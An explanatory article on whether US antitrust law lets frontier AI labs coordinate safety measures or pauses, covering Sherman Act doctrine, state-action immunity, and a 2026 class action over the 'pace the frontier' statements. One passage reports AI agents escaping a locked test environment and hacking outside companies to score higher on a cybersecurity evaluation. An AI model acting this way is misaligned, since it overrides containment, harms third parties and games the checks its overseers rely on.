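# Antitrust immunity for AI safety coordination under active government supervision

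## What do AI labs want to do together, and why does antitrust law come into it?

Several leaders of frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, now say that AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe and that the labs should slow down together. But these labs, of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known, compete hard for customers, and American antitrust law bars competing companies from agreeing not to compete. An agreement among rivals to slow down together is very close to what the Sherman Act of 1890, the oldest federal antitrust statute, forbids. In 2026, antitrust law became an obstacle, or at least a worry, for the labs.

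Some labs have therefore asked for antitrust immunity, also called an exemption. Under such a rule, nobody can punish or sue them over conduct that would otherwise break antitrust law.

### From shared warnings to a full pause

The labs could coordinate in many ways. From mildest to strongest, the main ones are:

- **Sharing threat information.** One lab warns the others about a new trick for getting past a model's safeguards, or about hackers who are using its product.
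- **Testing each other's models.** Engineers at one lab get access to a rival's model and look for dangerous behaviour that its makers missed.
- **Common safety standards.** The labs settle on the same tests or security measures, and each promises to apply them.
- **Agreed delays of release.** A finished model waits for a fixed period, or until it passes some test, before customers can use it.
- **Agreed limits on the pace of development.** The labs cap how fast their models may improve, or how much of the work of building the next AI they may hand to AI.
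- **A full pause.** Everyone stops training or releasing models above some level until stated conditions hold.

A lab that shares a warning or lets a rival test its model still decides alone what to build and when to sell it. If it agrees with competitors to a delay, a limit or a pause, it gives them a say in those decisions, and customers may get a product later than they would have under competition. Most of the legal problems come from such agreements. The hardest case is a coordinated pause, in which rival labs agree to stop or slow training or release under stated conditions.

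According to Anthropic, a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*), so a lab that wants to slow down has reason to bind its rivals too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* makes the same point using game theory. Suppose two labs would both rather see everyone slow down than see everyone race. Each still does better by racing, because it wins the market if its rival slows and avoids losing the market if its rival races. Both therefore race, and both end up with the outcome they liked less.

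A promise gets them out of this only if each can check that the other is keeping it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all labs to stop their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Labs do sometimes stop alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a security breach in the summer of 2026 forced his company to pause its own training. But OpenAI was responding to its own accident, which is much easier to justify to investors than stopping for the sake of the whole field.

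### What the law forbids, and who can enforce it

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Taken literally, that would outlaw much ordinary business, since any contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court has long read it to ban only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also applies only to agreements, so a lab that decides by itself to stop training for a year does not violate it, but two labs that agree to stop may.

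Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. For a narrow group of agreements, including price-fixing and limits on output, they apply the per se rule and condemn the agreement without considering its justification. Suppose the only four cement makers in a region agree to shut their kilns for three months. Under the per se rule, they cannot defend themselves by showing that kiln dust was making the neighbours ill. Felstead worries that a pause among AI labs has the same form, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. Under the rule of reason, the labs could at least offer a justification, but it might not help them, because courts count only benefits to competition and it is doubtful whether avoiding a catastrophe is one.

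Several kinds of plaintiff can bring an antitrust case, and none of them controls the others. The Department of Justice can file civil suits and, for the clearest offences, criminal charges. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also bring cases, and each state's attorney general can sue even if the federal agencies decide not to. Private plaintiffs, such as paying subscribers, can recover treble damages, which are three times their proven loss. If a jury found that subscribers had lost $1 billion, the judgment would be $3 billion, and each member of the conspiracy would be liable for all of it.

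This is why the kind of protection matters. Agency guidance is the weakest kind. Officials at the Justice Department and the FTC explain which collaborations they expect to leave alone, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still sue, courts need not follow the guidance, and a later administration can withdraw it. A defence is an argument a company makes after somebody has sued. It may well win, but by then the company has probably spent years handing over documents and paying lawyers. Immunity puts the conduct outside the reach of antitrust law, so a judge can dismiss the case early, whoever brought it.

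Felstead argued in Lawfare in March 2026 that uncertainty about antitrust law, real or perceived, already discourages labs from working together on safety. On this view, the harm comes before any ruling, because a lab's general counsel who expects years of litigation has good reason to advise against even a pause that a court would eventually uphold.

### How the question reached politics in 2026

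Anthropic started the public debate on 4 June with an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system would design and build its own successor. According to Axios, Anthropic was the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The company wrote that it would expect to slow down or stop if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates.

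On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

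It is less clear how many of the signers wanted to use the brake. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. But Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, wrote that to survive "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

Antitrust law became more prominent in September, when Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each lab would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately and unilaterally. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He warned that some useful forms of coordination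 under the second step are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

Amodei thought that government mediation would help, and that certain safety conversations between competitors would need a narrow antitrust waiver. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that governments would not have to take part in the talks, only permit them. Such a waiver would cover the talks, but it is hard to see how it would also cover any resulting agreement, which is what would slow the labs down.

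Altman wrote within a day that he agreed about the need to pace the frontier, and that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, posted "Dario is right." Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan (2026) reports both remarks in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, an article about the class action that four consumers filed on 18 September. The remarks are hard to reconcile with the claim that fear of antitrust law keeps the labs from working together, though it may keep them from signing agreements more than from meeting.

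Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks had already introduced a bill in July to exempt some cooperation among AI developers from antitrust law. Critics were not convinced that the labs needed any exemption, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

In November the discussion turned to what the labs would limit. Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits with perplexity as the shared measure, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better models have lower perplexity. During pretraining, the first stage of its training, a model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, and perplexity is *e* raised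 to that loss. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of guessing among seven equally likely words.

On 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. These limits would change over time, and the two men wanted labs to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, thought this was a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

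Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but doubted that a limit could be based on loss alone. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan also thought labs could easily game the measure, and expected that a cap on loss would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

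In Kaplan's summary of Pachocki's plan, each lab would individually adopt the common limits and commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so there is no case if every lab really does decide alone, but there may be one if each adopts the limits because the others have promised to.

Amodei (2026) instead set out principles for legislation in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also of 30 November. They include a compulsory wait before a new model may help to build the next. Such a law would remove most of the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys a binding legal duty is not conspiring with anyone. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Amodei proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14 days on its own. The gap gives some indication of how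 much longer a lab will wait when its rivals have to wait too. Congress has passed no such law, so for now any longer wait the labs want to share has to rest on an agreement.

### Four labs and a 90-day stop

It is easier to test the law against a definite agreement than against the word "pacing". Suppose that four frontier labs sign the following. If any one lab's model fails a named test for a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a defended computer network without human help, all four stop training above a compute threshold for 90 days. (A compute threshold is a set amount of calculation; training runs that need less of it may continue.)

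No labs are known to have signed this agreement. It simplifies a scheme from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing*, in which a developer whose model fails a test stops work on it. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the model meets defined safety thresholds. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That result supports pausing, but it does not settle whether a lab should stop because of a failure at another company.

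The four-lab agreement requires this. If the first lab's model fails on 1 March, the other three labs must also halt their large training runs until 30 May, even though their models passed. Their customers may wait up to three months longer for better models, and an antitrust plaintiff would plead that delay as the injury. The benefit is time to find out what went wrong, and most of the people this might protect are not customers of any of the four labs.

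American law already shields some private agreements that restrain competition. Under the doctrine of state-action immunity, federal antitrust law does not apply to such an agreement if a U.S. state has clearly adopted the policy behind it and actively supervises what the private parties do. The Supreme Court began the doctrine in *Parker v. Brown* (1943) and turned it into this two-part test in *Midcal* (1980). Under a similar arrangement for AI, the four labs would have immunity for their pause only as long as a public official reviewed its substance and could veto or change it. This would require much more of government than the permission to talk that Amodei requested in September.

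## Would a joint pause or shared testing break antitrust law today?

Most of what the labs want to do together, short of slowing down, is probably legal already. Sharing warnings and testing each other's models carry little legal risk, and common safety standards are usually safe if the labs write them fairly. An agreement to slow or stop development carries much more risk. No court has yet ruled on any such arrangement among AI labs, so lawyers have to predict from cases about engineers, dentists, college football and smog control.

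### Testing, warnings and standards

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety evaluations on the other's public models (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). It is hard to see what restraint of trade a plaintiff could allege. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, under which the plaintiff would first have to prove some harm to competition.

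Felstead faults the exercise for covering only released models. Testing before release would catch dangerous behaviour before customers had the product. It would also be riskier legally, because an engineer who tests a rival's unreleased model learns how good it is and roughly when it will ship, and the engineer's employer could conclude that it need not hurry. Labs can reduce this risk by having testers report to the rival's safety team and keep the results from their own colleagues who plan releases. Warnings need similar care. A lab that tells rivals which prompt gets past its safeguards reveals little about its business, but it would reveal a lot by adding that it is holding its launch for six weeks to fix the problem.

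Some agreements would be illegal however good their purpose. Felstead imagines two labs agreeing not to sell their safest models below a certain price, or not to undercut each other, so that both can afford safety research. That is price-fixing, which falls under the per se rule. The rule also covers agreements to divide up customers, such as one lab leaving hospitals to its rival so that each can specialise.

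Common standards are harder to classify, because labs that agree on a standard also agree, in effect, not to sell products that fail it. The Supreme Court made this point in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). It added, in a passage quoted in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* (O'Keefe, 2021), that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure prevents bias by members with an interest in stifling competition.

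The procedure failed in *Allied Tube*, where a private association that writes a widely adopted electrical code was deciding whether to approve plastic conduit for wiring. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and the plastic lost by four votes. The Court held that the antitrust laws applied to what the steel makers had done, even though many governments adopt the code as law. AI labs would face a similar temptation. If the four largest labs write a safety test that costs $50 million to run, their aim may be to protect the public or to protect themselves from smaller competitors. Open membership and outside experts would make it easier for the labs to prove that they meant to protect the public. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to apply the rule of reason to the work of standards development organisations.

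### Is a pause a limit on output?

Under the four-lab agreement, all four labs stop large training runs for 90 days if any lab's model fails a test. A plaintiff could argue that this is an agreement among competitors that delays better models for customers. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn price-fixing and output limits among competitors per se "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". If a judge puts the pause in this category, the plaintiff only has to prove the agreement and the resulting injury.

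But in *NCAA* itself, the Court applied the rule of reason instead of the per se rule. The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which runs American college sport, had limited how many football games its members could televise. The Court reasoned that the per se rule did not fit because colleges cannot sell a football season unless they first agree on some rules. It still struck down the television plan. Felstead infers from the opinion that courts may decline to use the per se rule when they lack experience with a type of arrangement, or when competitors must restrain themselves for the product to exist.

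The labs' better argument against per se condemnation is that courts lack experience with this kind of agreement. No court has judged an agreement that stops research when an outside test finds a danger. The labs would still have to get past *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), in which doctors who had agreed on maximum fees argued that judges knew too little about the health care industry to condemn them per se. The Court answered that the per se rule does not need a new justification for each industry. The labs would therefore need to show that the pause is a new kind of agreement, and the novelty of AI would not be enough. Their other argument, that AI cannot exist without a pause, would be hard to make because they already sell AI.

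The labs could also dispute that a pause limits output. During the 90 days, each lab would keep selling its current models to anyone at its own price, and only improvements would stop. A plaintiff would reply that these companies compete mostly on improvements, and that a monthly subscriber is partly paying for the next model.

O'Keefe suggests another way to avoid the per se rule, based on how courts treat "learned professions" such as law, medicine and engineering. On O'Keefe's reading of the cases, a professional body can have its ethical rules judged under the rule of reason if they do not directly affect price or the level of output and are meant to correct a market failure. The market failure here would be that AI engineers know much better than their customers whether a model is safe. So a society of AI engineers might adopt a code of ethics that forbids its members to build unsafe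 AI, as medical codes forbid unscientific treatment.

O'Keefe's best analogy is *Wilk v. American Medical Association*, in which chiropractors sued over a rule that kept doctors from associating professionally with them. In 1983 a federal appeals court held that the per se rule did not apply, because the doctors' motive of protecting patients raised delicate and novel questions. But the association lost at the next trial, where it could defend its conduct under the rule of reason but did not persuade the judge. The same appeals court upheld that result in 1990.

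O'Keefe claims only that there is a respectable argument for applying the rule of reason to the code of ethics, and does not predict that the code would survive it. The argument is weaker for the four-lab pause, because companies would sign it, it would directly limit what they make, and three of the four would have to stop although their own models had passed. A judge might still hesitate to condemn the pause without hearing the labs' justification, but a lab's lawyers cannot count on that.

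### Why a safety defence may fail anyway

Under the rule of reason, a court usually proceeds in three steps. First, the plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants must then show a benefit to competition that justifies the agreement. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way. The four labs would probably lose the first step if together they sold most of the best models. At the third step, a plaintiff would ask why the three labs that passed had to stop too. The labs might answer that their models resemble the one that failed, but whether that is true could vary from case to case.

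The second step may be the hardest, because of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred competitive bidding by forbidding members to discuss price with a potential client until the client had provisionally chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, inferior work and endanger the public.

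The trial court did not decide whether this was true, and the Supreme Court agreed that it didn't need to. Under the rule of reason, a court asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, and it rejects any defence "based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". The Court called the society's argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and said that engineers get no exception merely because they often work on large projects that affect public safety.

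O'Keefe points out that the society's argument closely resembles the usual case against an AI race, in which competition leads developers to spend too little on safety and the public bears the risk. But the Court left the society free to ask the trial court to let it adopt a narrower rule against deceptively low bids, since a rule against deception can help customers compare what they are buying.

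Felstead thinks a court might look more kindly on a monitored pause that only a failed evaluation can trigger, because the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI is vast and diffuse and falls mostly on people who are not parties to any transaction. The size of the risk does distinguish AI from the engineering work the Court considered in 1978. The point about third parties is weaker, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the Court ruled against the engineers' society despite knowing this.

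Arguing that a pause prevents harm to third parties may not even help the labs. O'Keefe reads a later case, *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), to mean that the benefits of a restraint must go to consumers in the market concerned, and that reducing a risk to the wider public does not count. On that reading, labs that paused to protect everyone would have to argue in court that the pause was good for their subscribers. They could say, perhaps correctly, that customers cannot judge whether a model is safe and that a pause lets them trust what they buy.

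The pause is better designed than the engineers' rule. The society banned competitive bidding on every project, even simple ones, while the labs would stop for a fixed time after a specific failure. That difference would help if a court were willing to weigh safety, but in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021) the Supreme Court again refused to treat a restraint more gently because it served an important social aim. The Court wrote that such requests belong in Congress.

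### The carmakers who agreed not to hurry

The closest precedent is the Justice Department's January 1969 lawsuit against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, filed in federal court in Los Angeles. The department alleged that the defendants had conspired since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing pollution-control equipment for cars.

The carmakers' 1955 agreement to share patents on pollution equipment royalty-free looked like responsible cooperation. According to the government, however, they had also agreed to install new devices only on a date that suited all of them, so that none could gain an advantage by moving early, and had tried several times to push that date back. In one episode, they told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. After the state approved devices made by independent companies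 in 1964, the carmakers found that they could have their own ready for 1966.

The companies settled the case before trial that autumn through a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, without admitting wrongdoing. They promised not to make agreements to hold back the development or installation of pollution controls. They also had to license patents to others without royalties, and accepted limits on joint statements to regulators about emission standards.

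A consent decree does not bind other courts as precedent, so AI labs could argue that the government never proved its theory. But the Justice Department treated an agreement among rivals to slow innovation as a violation of Section 1, even though it did not allege that the companies had sold fewer cars or fixed prices. That would weaken a lab's defense that a pause doesn't reduce output because current models stay on sale.

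The labs would have a very different purpose. The carmakers allegedly slowed down work that would have protected the public, while the labs would slow down dangerous work so that protection could catch up. An official deciding whether to sue would surely consider that purpose, but a judge might not be allowed to under *Professional Engineers*.

Farmers who blamed smog for damaging their crops also sued the carmakers. In 1973 a federal appeals court held that they could not recover antitrust damages, because their injury was outside the market that the alleged conspiracy had restrained. AI subscribers would not have this problem, because they buy the product directly and would claim that it got worse.

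### Four ways to arrange a pause

The legal risk of a pause depends on what the labs promise and to whom. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, and Felstead assesses each.

Under *voluntary pausing*, labs make no commitment. If a lab's model fails a test, public pressure is supposed to make that lab and the others pause. Felstead sees little antitrust risk as long as each lab truly decides for itself.

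In a *pausing agreement*, the labs contract with each other to hire a third party to run the tests, tell each other about failures, and stop certain research and development until models meet set thresholds. The four-lab agreement is one example. Felstead considers the antitrust risk substantial because the labs promise each other to produce less, and courts ordinarily condemn such promises per se.

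Alaga and Schuett also suggest a *mutual auditor*. Each lab signs a separate contract with the same outside evaluator and promises to pause whenever the evaluator reports a failure at that lab or another. Felstead finds this more defensible, particularly if the auditor is independent and applies objective tests that leave it no discretion. But a failure at one lab would still reduce its rivals' output.

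Companies that sign separate contracts with a third party may still be found to have agreed with each other. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers, one by one, to keep popular toys out of discount warehouse clubs. Each maker agreed on the understanding that its rivals would too. The Federal Trade Commission found that the toy makers had in effect agreed with each other, and a federal appeals court upheld that finding in 2000. A lab that signs with an auditor only because its rivals have signed is in much the same position as the toy makers.

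The fourth version replaces the promises with *legal requirements*, which would remove the antitrust problem but which the labs cannot produce by themselves.

Voluntary pausing is therefore the safest thing the labs can do without the government, and also the easiest to abandon. Suppose that three labs stop and the fourth suspects that one of them is still training in secret. It needs a way to check, and the labs need a reason to fear being caught cheating. So they write down the compute threshold, let inspectors read their data centre logs, and agree on a $500 million penalty for cheating. These terms make the pause much more credible, but they also give a plaintiff's lawyer a document that names the parties and sets out the restraint and the penalty for competing. Felstead calls this the "real quagmire", because commitment, notice, verification and penalties make a pause work and also prove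 that the agreement exists.

Price-fixing cartels also need monitoring and penalties, since each member is tempted to sell a little more than it promised. A judge who has seen sales audits and fines in such a cartel would see the data-centre logs and the $500 million as similar tools. Verification can create a separate antitrust problem if it shows each lab what its rivals are training and when they expect to finish. An independent inspector who reports only whether each lab complied would avoid most of that problem, but would not remove the antitrust risk of the agreement itself.

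The labs could reduce the antitrust risk by each agreeing to stop only when its own model fails. That would still be an agreement, but it would work more like a safety standard, and no lab would have to hold back a model that had passed. However, the other labs would carry on while the first one investigated, which is the racing problem that a coordinated pause is meant to solve.

### What the labs can do without immunity

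A lab that pauses on its own can announce the pause, explain it and hope that others follow. It can also commit to pausing in advance, for example by publishing which test results would make it stop.

OpenAI's charter shows how such a promise can become an agreement. The company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI does. Felstead observes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but that a rival would presumably have to consent to OpenAI's help. OpenAI expects to work out the details in "case-by-case agreements". At that point it might be agreeing with a competitor to release less, although the clause is so vague that it may never apply.

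Labs may also pause at the same time without breaking the law, as long as they have not agreed to do so. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), consumers accused regional telephone companies of staying out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed because the complaint described parallel behaviour but no facts that plausibly suggested an agreement. If one lab's model causes a serious accident and three others delay their releases that week, each may have reacted to the news independently.

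Courts look for further evidence, such as behaviour that would make no business sense unless rivals were doing the same. This is a particular problem for pauses. Anthropic has said publicly that pausing alone would achieve little, so if it paused at the same time as its rivals, a plaintiff would ask what had changed.

A proposal to coordinate can create antitrust risk even if no competitor accepts it. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, whose chief executive had told investors on a public call the terms on which it would end a price war with its only rival. The Commission did not claim that the rival had accepted. It relied on its own statute, which covers some invitations to collude and which private plaintiffs cannot use. A lab that says "we will pause if you will" at least has a public-spirited reason, but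 its lawyers would still want to review the statement first.

Labs are much freer when they talk to the government. Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, named after Supreme Court cases of 1961 and 1965, competitors may lobby together for a law even if they hope it will hurt competition. In *Noerr*, railroads ran a publicity campaign for laws that would burden the trucking industry, and the Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply. The labs can therefore jointly ask Congress for a compulsory pause or for antitrust immunity without first having immunity. The main exception is for sham petitions, where companies use the petitioning process to harass a rival and do not care about the result.

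The doctrine would not protect a pause that the labs used as leverage. In 1983, a group of lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees, and the city gave in. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal per se, even though the lawyers wanted legislation and many people thought they deserved the money. If the labs agreed to release nothing until Congress passed a safety law, they would take a similar risk.

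### Buist v. Anthropic

A case about the labs' actual conduct is already in court. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They allege that the companies agreed to pace the frontier without regulation or an antitrust exemption in place. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking for either.

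The suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is brought only under Section 1. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes its theory that competitors who agree to slow the improvement of their products are restricting output and quality. The plaintiffs seek treble damages, an injunction, and a jury trial.

The plaintiffs argue that the defendants made their agreement "in public", so they do not need leaked emails to prove it. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the public replies as the acceptance. They cite the replies from Musk and Altman, and one from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who called the essay the right path forward. Two days after the essay, Altman added that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". The plaintiffs also quote Amodei's remark that coordination would let labs slow down "without sacrificing commercial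 advantage".

According to Stan, the plaintiffs also present Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption as evidence of intent. *Noerr-Pennington* protects the labs from liability for asking the government for a waiver, but it does not necessarily keep the request out of evidence. In *Pennington*, the Supreme Court allowed judges to admit evidence of lobbying if it helps show the purpose of other conduct. A lab that wants immunity may therefore have to publicly admit that it sees a legal problem, and later explain that admission to a jury.

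An agreement can be public and unsigned. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and demanded restrictions on how other cinemas showed their films. The distributors largely complied. The Court held that this could be a conspiracy, even without direct talks among the distributors, because each knew the plan called for joint action and took part. The *Buist* plaintiffs need to show something similar.

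The evidence so far looks thin. The distributors in *Interstate Circuit* changed the terms on which they did business, whereas most of the September statements express opinions. Musk's "Dario is right" does not commit SpaceXAI to any speed limit. Altman's clearest commitment was to give outside evaluators access, which does not require OpenAI to slow down. Nobody has pointed to a promised rate of progress, a delayed model or a date. The defendants can argue that it was legal for four executives to agree with an essay.

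The private talks may matter more. The plaintiffs allege that company representatives have met regularly in a working group since July, and they rely on Lehane's confirmation that OpenAI was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The talks were probably lawful if they covered only testing and security, but the case becomes much stronger if they covered how fast to release models. According to Stan, the plaintiffs cite no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes, so they would have to get past a motion to dismiss before they could use discovery to find out what the talks covered. The case against SpaceXAI seems weakest, since OpenAI did not name it as part of those talks.

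Injury is the other weak point. The subscribers say they pay the same price for a product that improves more slowly than it would have under competition, which they call a quality-adjusted overcharge. Levine reports that they concede the effect has not yet shown up in products, because the alleged agreement dates only from September and models take months to develop. This hurts their claim for damages more than their claim for an injunction, which can rest on a threatened loss, though they would still have to persuade the judge that the threat is real.

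By 3 October, when Levine last updated the account, the plaintiffs had served all four companies, none had responded, and the court had not certified a class. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the other companies' responses on 15 October. Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins is scheduled to hold the first case conference on 23 December.

### An illustration of the damages

The plaintiffs would have to estimate the value of the missing improvements, and even a small loss per subscriber could produce a large total. For illustration, if four labs had a combined 20 million subscribers paying $20 a month each, and an illegal slowdown reduced the value of a subscription by 5% for six months, the total loss would be $120 million.

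- The subscribers pay 20 million × $20 × 6 = $2.4 billion.
- They lose 5% of that, or $120 million.
- Trebled, the damages are $360 million.

Each subscriber has lost $6. Hardly anyone would sue individually over $6, so such claims are brought as class actions. The 5% would be hard to establish, because an expert would have to estimate how much better the models would have been without the slowdown and how much more customers would have paid for them. The defendants would dispute that estimate.

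Each of the four labs would be liable for the whole $360 million, however small its share of the subscribers. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that a defendant who pays more than its share cannot make the others contribute. When one defendant settles, courts subtract the settlement from the trebled total. If three of the labs settled for $20 million each, the fourth could lose at trial and owe the remaining $300 million.

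## When does a state's involvement protect private firms, and what counts as active supervision?

The two conditions for state-action immunity, a clear state policy and active supervision, come from Supreme Court cases about raisins, wine, surgeons, title insurance and teeth whitening. If a state backed the four-lab pause, courts would use these cases to decide whether subscribers could still sue over it.

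### Raisins and federalism

The doctrine began with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Parker v. Brown* (1943). One district of California grew almost all the raisins Americans ate and nearly half the world's crop, and in 1940 the state began to restrict growers' sales. At least 20% of the crop went into a surplus pool, mostly for by-products and similar uses. Another 50% went into a "stabilization pool", from which a committee sold raisins to steady the market. Growers could sell the other 30% themselves. The price they received rose at once from $45 a ton to $55 or more. Anyone who sold raisins outside the programme risked a fine or prison.

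Brown, a raisin grower and packer, sued the officials who ran the programme. The Court assumed that growers who agreed on such a scheme among themselves would violate the Sherman Act, and that Congress could have forbidden states to run one. But it found nothing in the Act's wording or history to suggest that Congress had tried to. Because the states are sovereign under the Constitution except where Congress validly limits them, the Court would not infer from silence that Congress wanted to take away a state's control over its own officers.

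The Court upheld the programme because it was California's policy, and did not find that it was good for consumers. At least 90% of California's raisins left the state, so most of the people who paid the higher price could not vote there.

Growers took part in almost every stage of the programme, so it is not obvious that it was really California's policy. Ten growers had to petition for a programme, growers nominated the committee that drafted it, and 65% had to consent before it took effect. But the draft also had to go to a commission of the state's Director of Agriculture and eight people appointed by the governor, which held public hearings and could reject or change the draft. The Court treated the growers' vote as a condition the state had attached to its own regulation, not as an agreement among competitors. However, it warned that a state cannot protect people from the Sherman Act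 merely by authorising them to break it.

### Wine prices and the two-part test

In 1978 California charged Midcal Aluminum, a wine wholesaler, with selling 27 cases of wine for less than the price on the Gallo winery's schedule. State law required producers to file resale prices. If a producer had not set a price, wholesalers had to post one, and one wholesaler's posted price bound all the others in the same trading area. A merchant who sold for less could lose its licence. Midcal admitted the sales and challenged the law.

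In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc.* (1980) (*Midcal*), the Supreme Court drew two requirements for immunity from its earlier decisions. The restraint must be "clearly articulated and affirmatively expressed as state policy", and the state itself must actively supervise the policy. California met the first requirement because its legislature plainly meant to let producers fix resale prices. It did not meet the second, because officials did not set the prices, check whether they were reasonable, regulate the terms of the contracts, monitor the market or re-examine the programme. The Court therefore denied immunity, describing the state's role as "a gauzy cloak of state involvement" over what was really private price-fixing.

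California wrote the system into law, collected the price lists and punished merchants who undercut them, but it didn't decide whether the prices were justified. A state would make the same mistake if it fined any lab that broke the four-lab agreement but left the labs to choose the test, the compute threshold and the 90 days.

When a government imposes a restraint by itself, the firms that obey don't need this immunity. In *Fisher v. Berkeley* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held that competing landlords do not form a conspiracy by complying with the same city rent-control ordinance. If a state simply ordered the four labs to stop training, their compliance would not be an agreement either. Supervision matters when the labs write the terms and want the state to take responsibility for them.

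### How specific must the law be?

The Supreme Court once suggested that a state had to compel private conduct to protect it. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), a case about lawyers' fee schedules, it wrote that prompting the conduct was not enough. It gave up that idea for private firms in *Southern Motor Carriers v. United States* (1985), in which trucking companies had jointly proposed freight rates to state commissions. The federal government argued that a state has not clearly articulated a pricing policy unless it compels firms to follow it, but the Court rejected that argument, as *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance Co.* (1992) recounts. This helps the labs, because a state could permit a pause without requiring any lab to join.

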